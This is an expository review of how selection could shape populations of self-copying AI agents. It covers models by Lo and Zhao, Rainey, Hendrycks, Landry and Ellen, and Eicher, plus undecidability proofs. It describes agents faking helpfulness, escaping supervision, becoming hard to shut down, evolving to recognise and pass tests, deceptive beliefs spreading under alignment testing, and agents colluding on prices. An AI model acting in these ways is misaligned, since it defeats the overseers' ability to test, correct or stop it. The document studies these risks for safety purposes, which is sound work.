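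In one of Lo and Zhao's cases, disasters strike in 5% of generations, helping reduces successors by 10%, m is 2 and h is 1. The case assumes that people never make mistakes and that the lineage can't restore itself. A self-directed agent leaves more successors on average than a helpful one, 1.9 compared with 1.76. But the first disaster wipes out a purely self-directed lineage, and its chance of getting through 100 generations without one is about 0.6%.

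In this case, a lineage does best when half its agents help people. Suppose five disasters strike in 100 generations. The half-helpful lineage loses half its agents each time, while a lineage in which every agent helps loses none. But the half-helpful lineage grows by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.8 in each of the other 95 generations, so it ends up about five times as large. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but reduces its losses in disasters, even if no agent likes people or foresees the disaster.

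### How accurate and how necessary human help has to be

If people offer nothing except restoration, the share of helpful agents that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The other two terms subtract the help that reaches self-directed agents by mistake and the lineage's ability to restore itself.

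If disasters strike in only 2% of generations and the penalty for helping is still 10%, selection favours a lineage in which just 20% of the agents help, even under perfect conditions. It favours no help at all if people choose correctly less than about 86% of the time, or once the lineage can restore itself about 20% as well as people can, even if people never make mistakes. Selection could therefore stop favouring help for people long before an AI population could do without them.

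The limit on self-restoration is much stricter if all the agents in a lineage act alike, which is plausible for copies of one model. Such a lineage can't protect itself with little sacrifice by having only some of its agents help. With the same numbers, Lo and Zhao's formula for this case gives a limit of about 0.6% instead of 20%.

Insurance also loses value as disasters become rarer, so engineers who made data centres more reliable would weaken the incentive to help. People can avoid this problem by rewarding helpful agents in normal times. If the reward raises an agent's normal number of successors by a fraction B, selection favours a fully helpful lineage when

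(2s − 1)B ≥ c

If helping puts an agent at a 10% disadvantage and people correctly choose which agents to reward 90% of the time, a reward of 12.5% is enough to offset that disadvantage. This is the model's most practical result, but it still relies heavily on control, because people who decide which agents get extra computing power are doing much of what breeders do.

Punishment is harder to get right. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which people misjudge 10% of agents. Helping honestly reduces an agent's successors by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping supervision by 20%. Honest help leaves the most successors only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of the successors of any agent that people judge to be self-directed. With a heavier penalty, faking leaves more, because people still punish the honest agents they misjudge.

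### Whether enough help would last

Selection can also weaken the conditions that made helping worthwhile. A lineage might build its own repair systems, and in the model it stops helping altogether as soon as these give it more protection than helping does for the same resources. Growth in the number of agents could have a similar effect without any new technology. If a fixed number of technicians has to restore ten times as many agents, each agent gets a tenth as much help. This would not happen if a single software patch repaired every copy.

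People may also stop choosing agents carefully. Finding out which agents were helpful takes work, and anyone who leaves that work to others may get the same benefits. Lo and Zhao treat careful choosing as a heritable human trait and show that it dies out if everyone shares the benefits equally. Their model leaves out that real societies can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, so the growing independence of AI seems the more serious danger.

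Even if some help lasts, it may not be enough. If the influence of AI increases without limit as agents multiply, people can keep up their numbers only if the helpful share is above

harm / (harm + benefit)

where "harm" is how much self-directed activity slows human population growth and "benefit" is how much helpful activity speeds it up. Suppose the harm is twice the benefit. People then need two-thirds of the agents to be helpful, but selection in the case with 5% disasters settles at one half.

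If AI can't recover from disasters without people, a decline in the human population limits itself, because fewer people make fewer repairs, the AI population shrinks, and people can recover. If AI can grow quickly enough without people, the human population may shrink towards zero. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations of this second case with identical starting conditions. In the first, five disasters in the first human generation slowed AI growth enough for people to multiply and make their help more valuable. In the second, there was only one disaster in that generation, and the human population collapsed. In 52% of 1,000 such simulations, the share of helpful AI rose above the level people needed within ten human generations.

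Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which AI couldn't restore itself. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them, or 36.4% if people also gave a reward of 20%. These figures aren't probabilities, because nobody knows the true costs or how often disasters would strike, but they show that the favourable case needs several conditions to hold at once.

Selection may also be too slow to make a badly behaved population helpful. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people give up direct control, and in three cases the typical lineage mix took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to its long-run state. At two generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years. Agents that redesign themselves could change much faster, but they could also learn to repair themselves much sooner.

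### How people and AI could come to reproduce together

Partners have a stronger reason to cooperate if neither can reproduce without the other. This kind of dependence arose in the ancestors of animals and plants more than a billion years ago, when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a different kind of microbe. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. Mitochondria now reproduce only along with the cells they live in, so a mitochondrion that harms its cell generally hurts its own chances of reproducing.

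In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) argues that people and AI could form a similar partnership. This would need only a rule that every child receives a device with a copy of the AI their parents have shaped through use. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, natural selection would act on the combination. Over many generations, the partners might come to depend on each other so much that the rule was no longer necessary.

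Rainey supports this with an experiment on red and green bacteria, in which the green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours the experimenters kept 30 of 60 mixed communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose communities at random, the green bacteria had taken over all of them after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, both colours survived. Selecting communities can therefore protect a slow-growing partner from a fast-growing one, which is encouraging because people would reproduce much more slowly than their artificial partners. But the experimenters did the selecting in every round, so the survival of both colours depended on them.

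The inheritance rule would also work poorly with AI as companies sell it now. Selection on families requires each family's AI to differ from other families' and to pass mainly from parent to child. If a company sends the same update to every household, most of the differences disappear, and the company's decisions affect how the AI changes far more than who has children does. The AI would also go through perhaps 25 to 120 generations for each human one, so it could change considerably before selection on families had much effect.

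*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes two other routes. AI lineages might reproduce independently and then form partnerships with people, much as the bacterium did with the archaeon. Or a lasting AI system that doesn't reproduce might change which people do well and have children, although this alone wouldn't create a joint lineage. Rainey also suggests that a company could store its routines and decisions in an AI, copy the AI to a new business and recruit new staff there. Markets would then favour the combinations of AI and company that copied themselves best. This could happen much sooner than selection on families because it doesn't depend on children growing up.

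Shared reproduction would not guarantee people much say in the partnership. Mitochondria lost most of their genes, and the cell nucleus, which came from the archaeon, took over most of the regulation. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they created AI. In the kind of company he describes, staff might keep their jobs only if they complied with the AI's decisions. He had also warned earlier that a state or religious group could alter the AI that children inherit to serve the group's own aims.

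### Symbiosis instead of obedience

Friederich and Boudry argued together that breeding can make AI docile, but Friederich has also argued that docility is dangerous in very capable systems. He is concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at almost everything. If AGI systems always tried to do what their operators wanted, the operators would gain enormous power. Friederich thinks somebody would almost certainly abuse that power eventually, and that the result could be human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

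He therefore suggests that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should treat it as a social project that takes generations. The aim would be AGI that lives in symbiosis with people and isn't bound to obey any operator. Such AGI could refuse to build a dictatorship, which addresses the case of a dictator who has perfect control over a million agents.

But they could also refuse a reasonable order to stop copying themselves. Friederich offers only tentative ideas about how the arrangement would look, and he considers whether obedient AGI might be a useful step towards it. That step would bring back the problem he wants to avoid, because the first operators would have to give up their power voluntarily. He has since come to think that governments may have to slow AGI development radically for it to turn out well. Slowing down makes sense if symbiosis takes generations to develop, but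 it would require people to have a good deal of control at the start.

### Norms that AI systems would have reason to keep

A population that nobody directs might still follow rules. Norms among people often survive without a central authority because most people benefit from them, and something similar might happen among AI systems. *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* starts from the concern that values imposed by people may not survive as AI systems repeatedly redesign themselves. Values that AI systems have their own reasons to keep might last longer. For instance, very capable AI systems would share an interest in preventing reckless experiments or unlimited competition from destroying them all.

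One possible norm would protect every individual, whatever its abilities. If the most powerful AI system has a 10% chance of losing its lead each decade, its chance of keeping the lead for a century is only about 35%, so it has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak. The same rules would protect people if "individual" includes them. Another version would protect every being that can have experiences, including people, animals and any conscious AI.

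Each version works only if a particular kind of AI system holds a large share of the power. The first requires long-lived individuals that care about their own future, and a swarm of agents that each exist for an hour may contain none. The second requires conscious AI systems, and nobody knows how to tell whether a system is conscious.

A more basic difficulty is that an AI system might one day be among the weaker AI systems, but it has no reason to expect to become a human. A norm that protects only AI systems would therefore serve it just as well. People might be able to keep a norm that also protects humans if AI systems found it hard to exclude anyone without weakening their own protection. That could happen if people and AI merged so gradually that no clear line separated them. But if purely artificial systems worked better than mixed ones, competition could remove the mixed ones and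 make the line clear again.

To protect people, AI systems would also have to give up some resources. People need food, clean air and moderate temperatures, while machines mainly need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. A norm against killing people would not be enough if AI systems were free to take the land and energy that people need to live.

### What people would have left to bargain with

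A partnership can increase people's numbers without making them free or happy. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them and their eggs, but many chickens live in crowded sheds. Lo and Zhao measure only human population growth, so their model would count a world full of people who had no say over their lives as a success. That world would fail a test of population safety that included autonomy among its minimum requirements.

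People could insist on better terms as long as AI needed them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) traces this leverage to what people supply to AI and the harm they could do to it if bargaining failed. Once AI systems ran power stations, made chips and repaired data centres, people would have little left to supply. They might still be able to cut off the electricity, but probably not if AI systems also guarded it. The paper argues that a mutualism lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI, which requires either enough leverage or sufficiently aligned AI. It concludes that as AI becomes more capable, the relationship will come to depend on alignment, and that alignment will last only if someone reliably penalises the AI variants that lack it.

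Without such sanctions, lineages could free-ride on the restraint of others. If most lineages keep people healthy and well equipped, people can repair data centres that every lineage uses, including those that contribute nothing. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% each generation, and people restore helpful and self-directed agents equally often. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the ratio of the fully helpful lineage's size to the self-directed lineage's size has fallen to about 8% of its starting value.

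People could sanction free-riders directly only if they could still identify them and withhold something the free-riders needed. Other AI systems might do it on people's behalf, and would have good reason to if the free-riders harmed them too. They would have much less reason to act against a lineage that treated other AI systems fairly and took only from people.

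## The view that neither control nor safety can last

Some writers think, for three separate reasons, that breeding, permits, built-in limits and mutual dependence would all fail eventually. Dan Hendrycks argues that competition favours selfish AI, though he thinks people may be able to resist this. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that a self-sufficient population of machines would make the Earth uninhabitable for people, however well it behaved at first. Several computer scientists base their argument on mathematical limits to what anyone can predict about a program.

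### Competition and selfish agents

Hendrycks, the AI safety researcher whom Boudry and Friederich were answering, made his argument in 2023. It has two premises:

- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the exceptions found in nature wouldn't protect people from AI.
- Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures.

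He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whatever its motives. A male lion that kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate with him is selfish in this sense.

Suppose one company tells its marketing agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The competitor's agent can do everything the first agent can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. If it wins more business, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken supervision too, because companies that keep checking their agents' work have higher costs. A company checks carefully at first, relaxes after months without a mistake, and eventually lets the agent spend money and hire people.

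Agents could also become hard to shut down without wanting to survive. A hospital's staff will hesitate to switch off an agent that their daily work depends on, but they can easily remove one that nobody relies on. After many such decisions, most of the remaining agents will be hard to remove.

Hendrycks doubts that the reasons animals help one another would lead AI agents to help people. Animals often help relatives, which share many of their genes, but AI agents would be much more closely related to each other than to humans. Cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but a group of agents would gain nothing by including people who did every task worse.

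Hendrycks argues that people could count on more intelligent agents to be more moral only if moral truths exist, acting on them is good for humans, and agents that know them also follow them. If each of these conditions had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 34%.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Modern systems learn for themselves and perform much better, but their developers don't fully understand how they work. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that AI will become selfish, because a system can be obedient even if people don't understand how it works.

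Hendrycks proposes that developers design better training objectives and build in checks that work like a conscience. Regulators and coalitions of cooperative AI systems could also restrain selfish ones. He expects each measure to have gaps, so he recommends combining them. He also accepts that unprecedented coordination could stop the competition itself, so he is describing a tendency rather than claiming that lasting control or safety is impossible.

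### Whether steady pressure has to win

One can accept that selection favours selfishness and still deny that it will dominate AI development. In business, for example, courts, audits and the fear of a bad reputation keep most firms reasonably honest, even though the temptation to cheat never goes away.

As with the deceptive assistants, an imperfect test can outweigh an advantage in copying. In a made-up example, selfish agents leave 20% more copies than helpful ones, but inspectors remove 30% of them before they reproduce, so their relative fitness is 0.84. If 1% of the copies that helpful agents leave also turn out selfish, the selfish share of the population settles at

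0.01 / (1 − 0.84) ≈ 6%

It can stay there indefinitely, although selfish agents keep appearing.

Hendrycks answers that the inspectors' opponents would change much faster than the inspectors. He thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, and he expects companies to keep pressing for less oversight. A stable 6% might also be far too many if a single selfish agent could do irreversible harm. Counter-pressure from human institutions can last for a long time, but the people those institutions restrain are no more intelligent than the people who run them.

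### Substrate-needs convergence

Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, and Ellen, whom he has mentored, make a much stronger claim. They call their theory "substrate-needs convergence", after the needs of the physical material, or substrate, that machines are made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and last a long time. The argument goes roughly as follows:

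1. A machine ecosystem becomes self-sufficient. It makes, powers and repairs all its own parts, and people no longer decide which parts it reproduces.
2. The parts vary. Software changes as it learns, and machines redesign and replace their hardware.
3. Every part affects its surroundings, and some of these effects help it to last longer or lead to more parts like it.
4. Parts with such effects become more common, even if no AI system intended or noticed the effects.
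5. Machines thrive in conditions that would kill people. Chips don't need oxygen, for example, and they tolerate a wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do.
6. The surroundings therefore change, little by little, to suit machines.
7. No control system inside the ecosystem can detect and correct all these effects, so they eventually build up until people can't survive.

For instance, one of two automated factory designs might happen to dry out the air around it. Dry air slows corrosion, so factories of that design would have longer-lasting machines and could build more copies of themselves. After enough generations, most factories would dry out the air and damage nearby farmland, even though nobody programmed them to do this and they had no goal of harming farmers.

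Landry and Ellen don't assume that the machines want anything, unlike the more familiar argument that an AI system with almost any goal will want resources and power because they help it reach that goal. They intend their argument to apply even to an ecosystem that starts out perfectly aligned, so they don't think alignment research can solve the problem. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that people can be safe only if they never build such a system. Landry has estimated that extinction across the whole ecosystem would take less than 500 years.

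The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because tolerating more conditions than people do isn't the same as needing different ones. A chip that works equally well in a cold room and a hot one doesn't require a change in climate. Manufacturing requires extreme conditions, but a factory can create them indoors. The argument is more convincing if the ecosystem keeps growing, because it will then need more land, energy and raw materials, whatever temperatures its chips can tolerate.

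### Whether an ecosystem could correct itself

Ellen argues that a control system has to detect effects, model them, work out their consequences, compare these with what people need, and correct the harmful ones. Sensors miss things, models leave things out, and corrections arrive late. Monitoring all the side effects of one part also takes many other parts, which have side effects of their own, so adding controllers creates more to control.

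But safety may not require control of every side effect, contrary to the argument's premise. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules. An AI system could similarly measure oxygen, temperature and poisons, and act whenever any of them left a safe range, whichever machine was responsible.

Landry and Ellen could answer that people don't know everything they would need to measure. For decades before anybody understood the danger, refrigerators and spray cans released chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments then agreed to phase those chemicals out, and they could do so because people still decided what factories made. In a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, the machines would have to make the correction themselves.

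An intelligent self-replicating population might be able to stop selection from making it unsafe because, unlike animals, it could foresee what selection would do to its descendants. If it cared about people, it could build successors only from checked designs, reject factories that dried out farmland, or shut itself down. Selection would still favour harmful parts, but these decisions would stop them from spreading. Many people already limit their own reproduction by having fewer children than they could raise.

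Ellen replies that no planner can model all the ways its machines interact with the world. Methods that correct errors in stored data don't help much, because they can confirm that a factory's software is unchanged but can't show what the factory is doing to the air. He also expects selection to act against the control system, because restraint uses resources and parts that escape it will reproduce faster. He compares the controls to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and says evolution would tend to remove such a system.

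This last point is serious because self-restraint has to cover every lineage. Suppose a million agents agree to stop growing in number, but one agent's lineage grows by 5% per generation. It will outnumber the rest after about 283 generations. The million could easily stop that lineage at the start if they noticed it.

Ellen distinguishes the claim that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction will stay below some chosen limit from the claim that the risk will rise towards 100%. Imperfect control supports the first claim but doesn't prove the second, because the effects that escape correction might stay small or cancel out. Ellen writes that all control is incomplete, and that the question is whether people can have at least as much control as they need. To prove that extinction is inevitable, somebody would have to compare these two amounts of control.

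*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* notes that some researchers consider the theory provably true, but argues only that it is plausible, since a proof would need much more rigour and evidence.

### Why no program can detect every virus

The remaining argument starts from actual proofs. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can change other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. He proved that no detector can recognise every virus without ever making a mistake:

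1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. For any program, it always finishes and correctly says whether that program spreads.
2. Now imagine a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts.
3. If the detector says that the program spreads, it doesn't spread, so the detector is wrong.
4. If the detector says that the program doesn't spread, it does, so the detector is wrong again.
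5. A perfect detector therefore can't exist.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Cohen used a similar proof to show that it is undecidable whether two evolved versions of a program are equivalent. So no universal test can determine whether a modified successor in a lineage behaves like its parent.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same kind of reasoning to harm. It starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for all programs. For any program T, there could be a second program that runs T in isolation and harms somebody if and only if T finishes. A perfect test for harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

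To get from programs in general to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no procedure could block its harmful actions while allowing all the others. They also cite Rice's theorem, under which any question about what programs do is undecidable if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether a program will ever copy itself is such a question.

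### Running only what people can check

A question that is undecidable for programs in general can still be easy to answer for many of them. For example, a program with no loops will clearly finish. People could therefore refuse to run any program they couldn't check, so they would not have to deal with every possible program, contrary to the assumption. Engineers already use mathematical proofs to verify some programs for safety-critical jobs, such as scheduling trains.

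Alfonseca and colleagues answer that these methods work only for very restricted programs. They think a system simple enough to verify couldn't solve the problems people want superintelligence for, such as epidemics and climate change. This is probably true if the aim is to verify everything an agent might do, but limiting its copies requires much less. The launch service in the hospital example could check a file's hash and count the copies without predicting their behaviour. It also didn't need to know whether an agent would ever finish, because it stopped every agent after six hours.

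Undecidability is therefore a bigger problem for safety than for population control. A host can enforce a time limit on a program it doesn't understand, as long as the host is secure. But the limit doesn't show whether the program will hurt anyone in its first six hours.

Virus detectors can be useful even if they aren't perfect. David Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, points out that a detector could be right almost all the time. It could catch every virus if users accepted that it would also reject some harmless programs. Another option is to change a suspicious program before running it, for instance by sending everything it writes to temporary files and deleting them afterwards.

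Evans adds that the proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in theory one could solve the halting problem for it by waiting until it stopped or repeated a state. This is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Cohen also accepted that defenders can detect any particular virus, although some virus can get past any given detector. He considered isolation the only provably safe policy, but it would prevent people from sharing programs at all. He expected viruses and defences to coexist, with the balance shifting as both evolved.

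Evolution makes a detector's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a detector removes 90% of ordinary agents in each generation but never catches a rare type that makes up 1% of the population. If both types otherwise reproduce equally well, the rare type will make up 91% of the survivors after three generations. A detector that is right 90% of the time on today's agents may therefore be nearly useless on their descendants unless somebody keeps improving it.

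### Prediction and the demand for certainty

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. A person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But people can often limit actions that they can't predict. For example, few people could guess a strong chess program's next move, but the rules restrict it to legal moves. Limiting AI agents in this way depends on whether people can enforce the agents' rules as reliably as the rules of chess.

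In his later paper on controllability, Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This shows that no system can carry out every possible order, but it leaves open whether a system can follow sensible ones, such as an order to stop copying itself.

Yampolskiy also quotes a proof that nobody can control all advanced AI everywhere. Even if one program is provably safe, somebody could remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody could recall it. The proof assumes that people are free to do this. Supporters of central control would reject that assumption because they want to take that freedom away, but they would then have to show that their controls could work everywhere.

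The disagreement is partly about how much safety is enough. Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and he argues that partial safety isn't enough when the possible harm is extinction. Nobody can promise complete safety for aeroplanes or vaccines either, but extinction, unlike a plane crash, would leave nobody to learn from it. Partial safety is still worth having, because a 1% chance of extinction is much better than a 50% chance.

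Whether safety could last depends on how the risk of extinction changes over time. If that risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.004%. If people instead halve the annual risk every ten years, starting from 1%, their chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%.

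## Whether alignment survives copying, selection and interaction

People can't keep reducing the risk from AI agents if each generation of agents is less safe than the one before. Developers try to make agents safe mainly by aligning and testing one model at a time. Cadotte argues that a model can pass every such test and still found an unsafe population. This could happen in three ways:

- Descendants may differ from the model that developers tested, because agents change their notes, instructions or code and pass the changes on.
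- Selection may make a risky variant common, even if every agent goes on behaving exactly as it did in its test.
- Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together.

Exact copying prevents unwanted changes in whatever it covers. It doesn't stop selection among existing variants or show how agents will treat one another.

### The Price equation

An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes during copying. Cadotte applies a version of it to AI agents. Let z be a heritable trait that one can measure, such as the chance that an agent breaks the rules when it copies itself, and let z̄ be the average of z over the whole population. From one generation to the next, this average changes by

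Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here w is the number of successors an agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with a high z tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The first term is therefore the effect of selection.

In the second term, Δz is the difference between an agent's trait and the average trait of its successors. E means the average over all parents, and multiplying by w gives more weight to parents with more successors. This term measures the effect of transmission, which includes copying errors, edited instructions, further training and anything else that makes successors differ from their parents.

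If every copy is exact, Δz is zero and the transmission term disappears. The selection term remains unless all agents have the same z or z is uncorrelated with how many successors they leave. Dividing by w̄ removes the effect of overall growth, so the equation describes a population's makeup, not its size.

The equation holds for any population, so it doesn't by itself imply that AI agents will become more dangerous. If risky agents leave fewer successors than safe ones, selection shifts the population toward safety.

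### How a population can become riskier when no agent changes

A hypothetical population contains two variants of an agent. Each time an agent copies itself, the chance that it makes an unauthorised copy is 0.1% for the low-risk variant and 2% for the high-risk variant. High-risk agents start at 1% of the population, but each leaves 10% more successors than a low-risk agent. All copies are exact. Auditors approve the population if the average chance of an unauthorised copy is at most 1%.

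If f is the high-risk share after t generations, then

f / (1 − f) = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1.1ᵗ

and the population average is 0.1% + 1.9% × f. This gives:

| Generation | High-risk share | Average chance of an unauthorised copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 0.22% |
| 40 | 31.4% | 0.70% |
| 48 | 49.5% | 1.04% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 1.99% |

The population passes the first audit by a wide margin but breaks the limit in generation 48, although no individual agent has changed. If high-risk agents each made 10% more copying attempts, auditors who averaged over attempts instead of agents would see the limit broken one generation earlier.

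The change is very slow at first. In the first generation, the selection term adds 0.0019 percentage points to the average. When the two variants are equally common, it adds about 0.045 points, or 24 times as much. Auditors who saw the average barely move over ten generations might wrongly conclude that the population was stable.

Now suppose copying isn't exact, and 0.5% of the successors of low-risk agents are high-risk. In the first generation, the transmission term adds about 0.0094 points, five times as much as selection. Small changes during copying can therefore matter more than selection while the risky variant is still rare.

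Selection can increase unauthorised copying even when the number of copying attempts is fixed. Cadotte shows this in a case with ten attempts in each of eight generations. At the start, a tenth of the agents are high-risk, with a 51% chance of an unauthorised copy at each attempt, while the others have a 1% chance. The expected total is 4.8 unauthorised copies if both variants reproduce equally well, and about 22.3 if high-risk agents leave twice as many successors.

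Chance also matters in small populations. If only one of 100 agents is high-risk, a 10% advantage gives its lineage only about a one in six chance of taking over, because the lineage will probably die out while it is still small. With 100 high-risk agents among 10,000, the share is the same but a takeover is almost certain unless someone intervenes. A small trial could therefore miss a takeover that would happen in a large deployment.

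### Agents that change with experience

An agent can also drift from its trained behavior without any change to its weights. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to use a programming tool on mathematics problems. The models then worked on easy problems they could solve without the tool. The scoring deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for answering directly, so direct answers earned more. After each problem, the model received a record of its past choices and rewards. Finally, it tried one of 157 hard problems, which often required the tool.

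The researchers compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows a model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better answer in each pair. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score best.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, no experience | After five rounds | Hard problems solved, no experience | After five rounds |
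|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Both trained versions of Qwen began ahead of the untrained one and ended slightly behind it. A few rounds of experience outweighed the training, even though the weights stayed the same. If an agent like this passed its record to its copies, they would inherit the drift, and a hash of the weights would not detect it.

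The models learned to avoid a programming tool, which was sensible on easy problems and harmful on hard ones. Agents could learn unsafe habits in the same way. For example, an agent that skipped a safety check 50 times without an accident could learn to keep skipping it. The experiment didn't involve reproduction, though, and avoiding a programming tool isn't morally wrong.

Cadotte cites Lin and colleagues (2026), who describe how agents that start new instances can pass security weaknesses on to them. Wang and colleagues (2026) show that, under their assumptions, a system that evolves continuously in complete isolation can't be guaranteed to stay safe. They suggest external checks and a way to restore earlier versions.

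### Selection for passing the test

Tests can change what evolves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects stories from researchers whose simulated organisms surprised them. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent.

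The programs got faster anyway. Ofria's test always used the same inputs, and he discovered that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When he gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, the programs evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed by luck. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking how fast lineages reproduced in the main environment and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

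A program that happened to stop during the test left more descendants than one that didn't, much as in Richards's experiment with random 32-byte programs. A language model could get the same benefit much more easily if it recognised a test from its wording.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) asks whether repeated alignment testing could favour deception in a population of AI models. Eicher represents each model as a set of "beliefs" rather than using real language models. Each belief has a true value (the good or harm it does in the world) and an alignment signal (how well it scores on a test). A deceptive belief does harm but scores well. Models with better test scores have more successors.

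In the simplest version, true value and alignment signal both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ (rho) between them. The share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, harmful beliefs that score well on the test ("deceptive" beliefs) make up 25% of all beliefs if test scores are uncorrelated with true value (ρ = 0), about 10% if ρ is 0.8, and none if the test is perfect. When ρ was 0, selection raised the deceptive share to about 35% because it removed low-scoring beliefs whether or not they were harmful.

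Eicher then made the test's task harder. Beliefs came from three groups, and the helpful and deceptive groups both had an average test score of 0.7, although their average true values were 0.7 and −0.7. Eicher tried several changes to this simulation, with about 50 runs of each:

- Making the test steadily better at detecting true value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the average test score by 0.10.
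- Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value by 0.06.
- Random mutation raised the average test score by 0.15, more than any other change.
- Combining better detection, updated questions and mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.12, with no significant change in the test score.

Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough, because better detection helped only with a large drop in "fitness", Eicher's name for the average test score. In the simulation, a model's success depends on how its score compares with other models' scores, so a lower average doesn't mean fewer successors overall. The drop is better understood as a commercial problem, since developers might resist a test that made all their models look worse.

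The results also depend on a starting population in which many harmful beliefs score as well as helpful ones. Even the three measures combined left deceptive beliefs in the population. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so one of them may be unnecessary. Still, the simulation gives good reason to be suspicious of rising test scores, because scores rose most when models could mutate and selection was strong, while true value fell slightly.

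### Groups of agents that fail together

An evaluator who tests agents one at a time can miss problems that arise only in groups. For example, ten agents that each obey a £1,000 spending limit can together spend £10,000, even if their shared budget is only £5,000.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in fixed groups of agents that didn't reproduce. In one experiment, three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 each. They set prices over ten rounds and could message one another. Competition should have pushed prices down towards 10, and nobody had told the agents to cooperate. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed high.

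With basic instructions to maximise profit, the agents raised prices together in one run out of five. They did so in none of five when the instructions also recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when the instructions added a patient, reward-seeking personality as well. A seller that charged a high price alone would have lost its customers. Five runs for each set of instructions are too few to show which instructions matter, but they show that agents can raise prices together without being told to.

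In another experiment, three agents needed 30 hours on a shared processor but had only 20 cheap hours between them. An agent that finished a session could move one of the others to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other and use up the cheap time, leaving the second unable to afford to finish. Charging $80 for the move made this less common. Agents could also fail by avoiding work. In all three runs of a project that included two badly paid tasks, three agents left at least one task uncovered.

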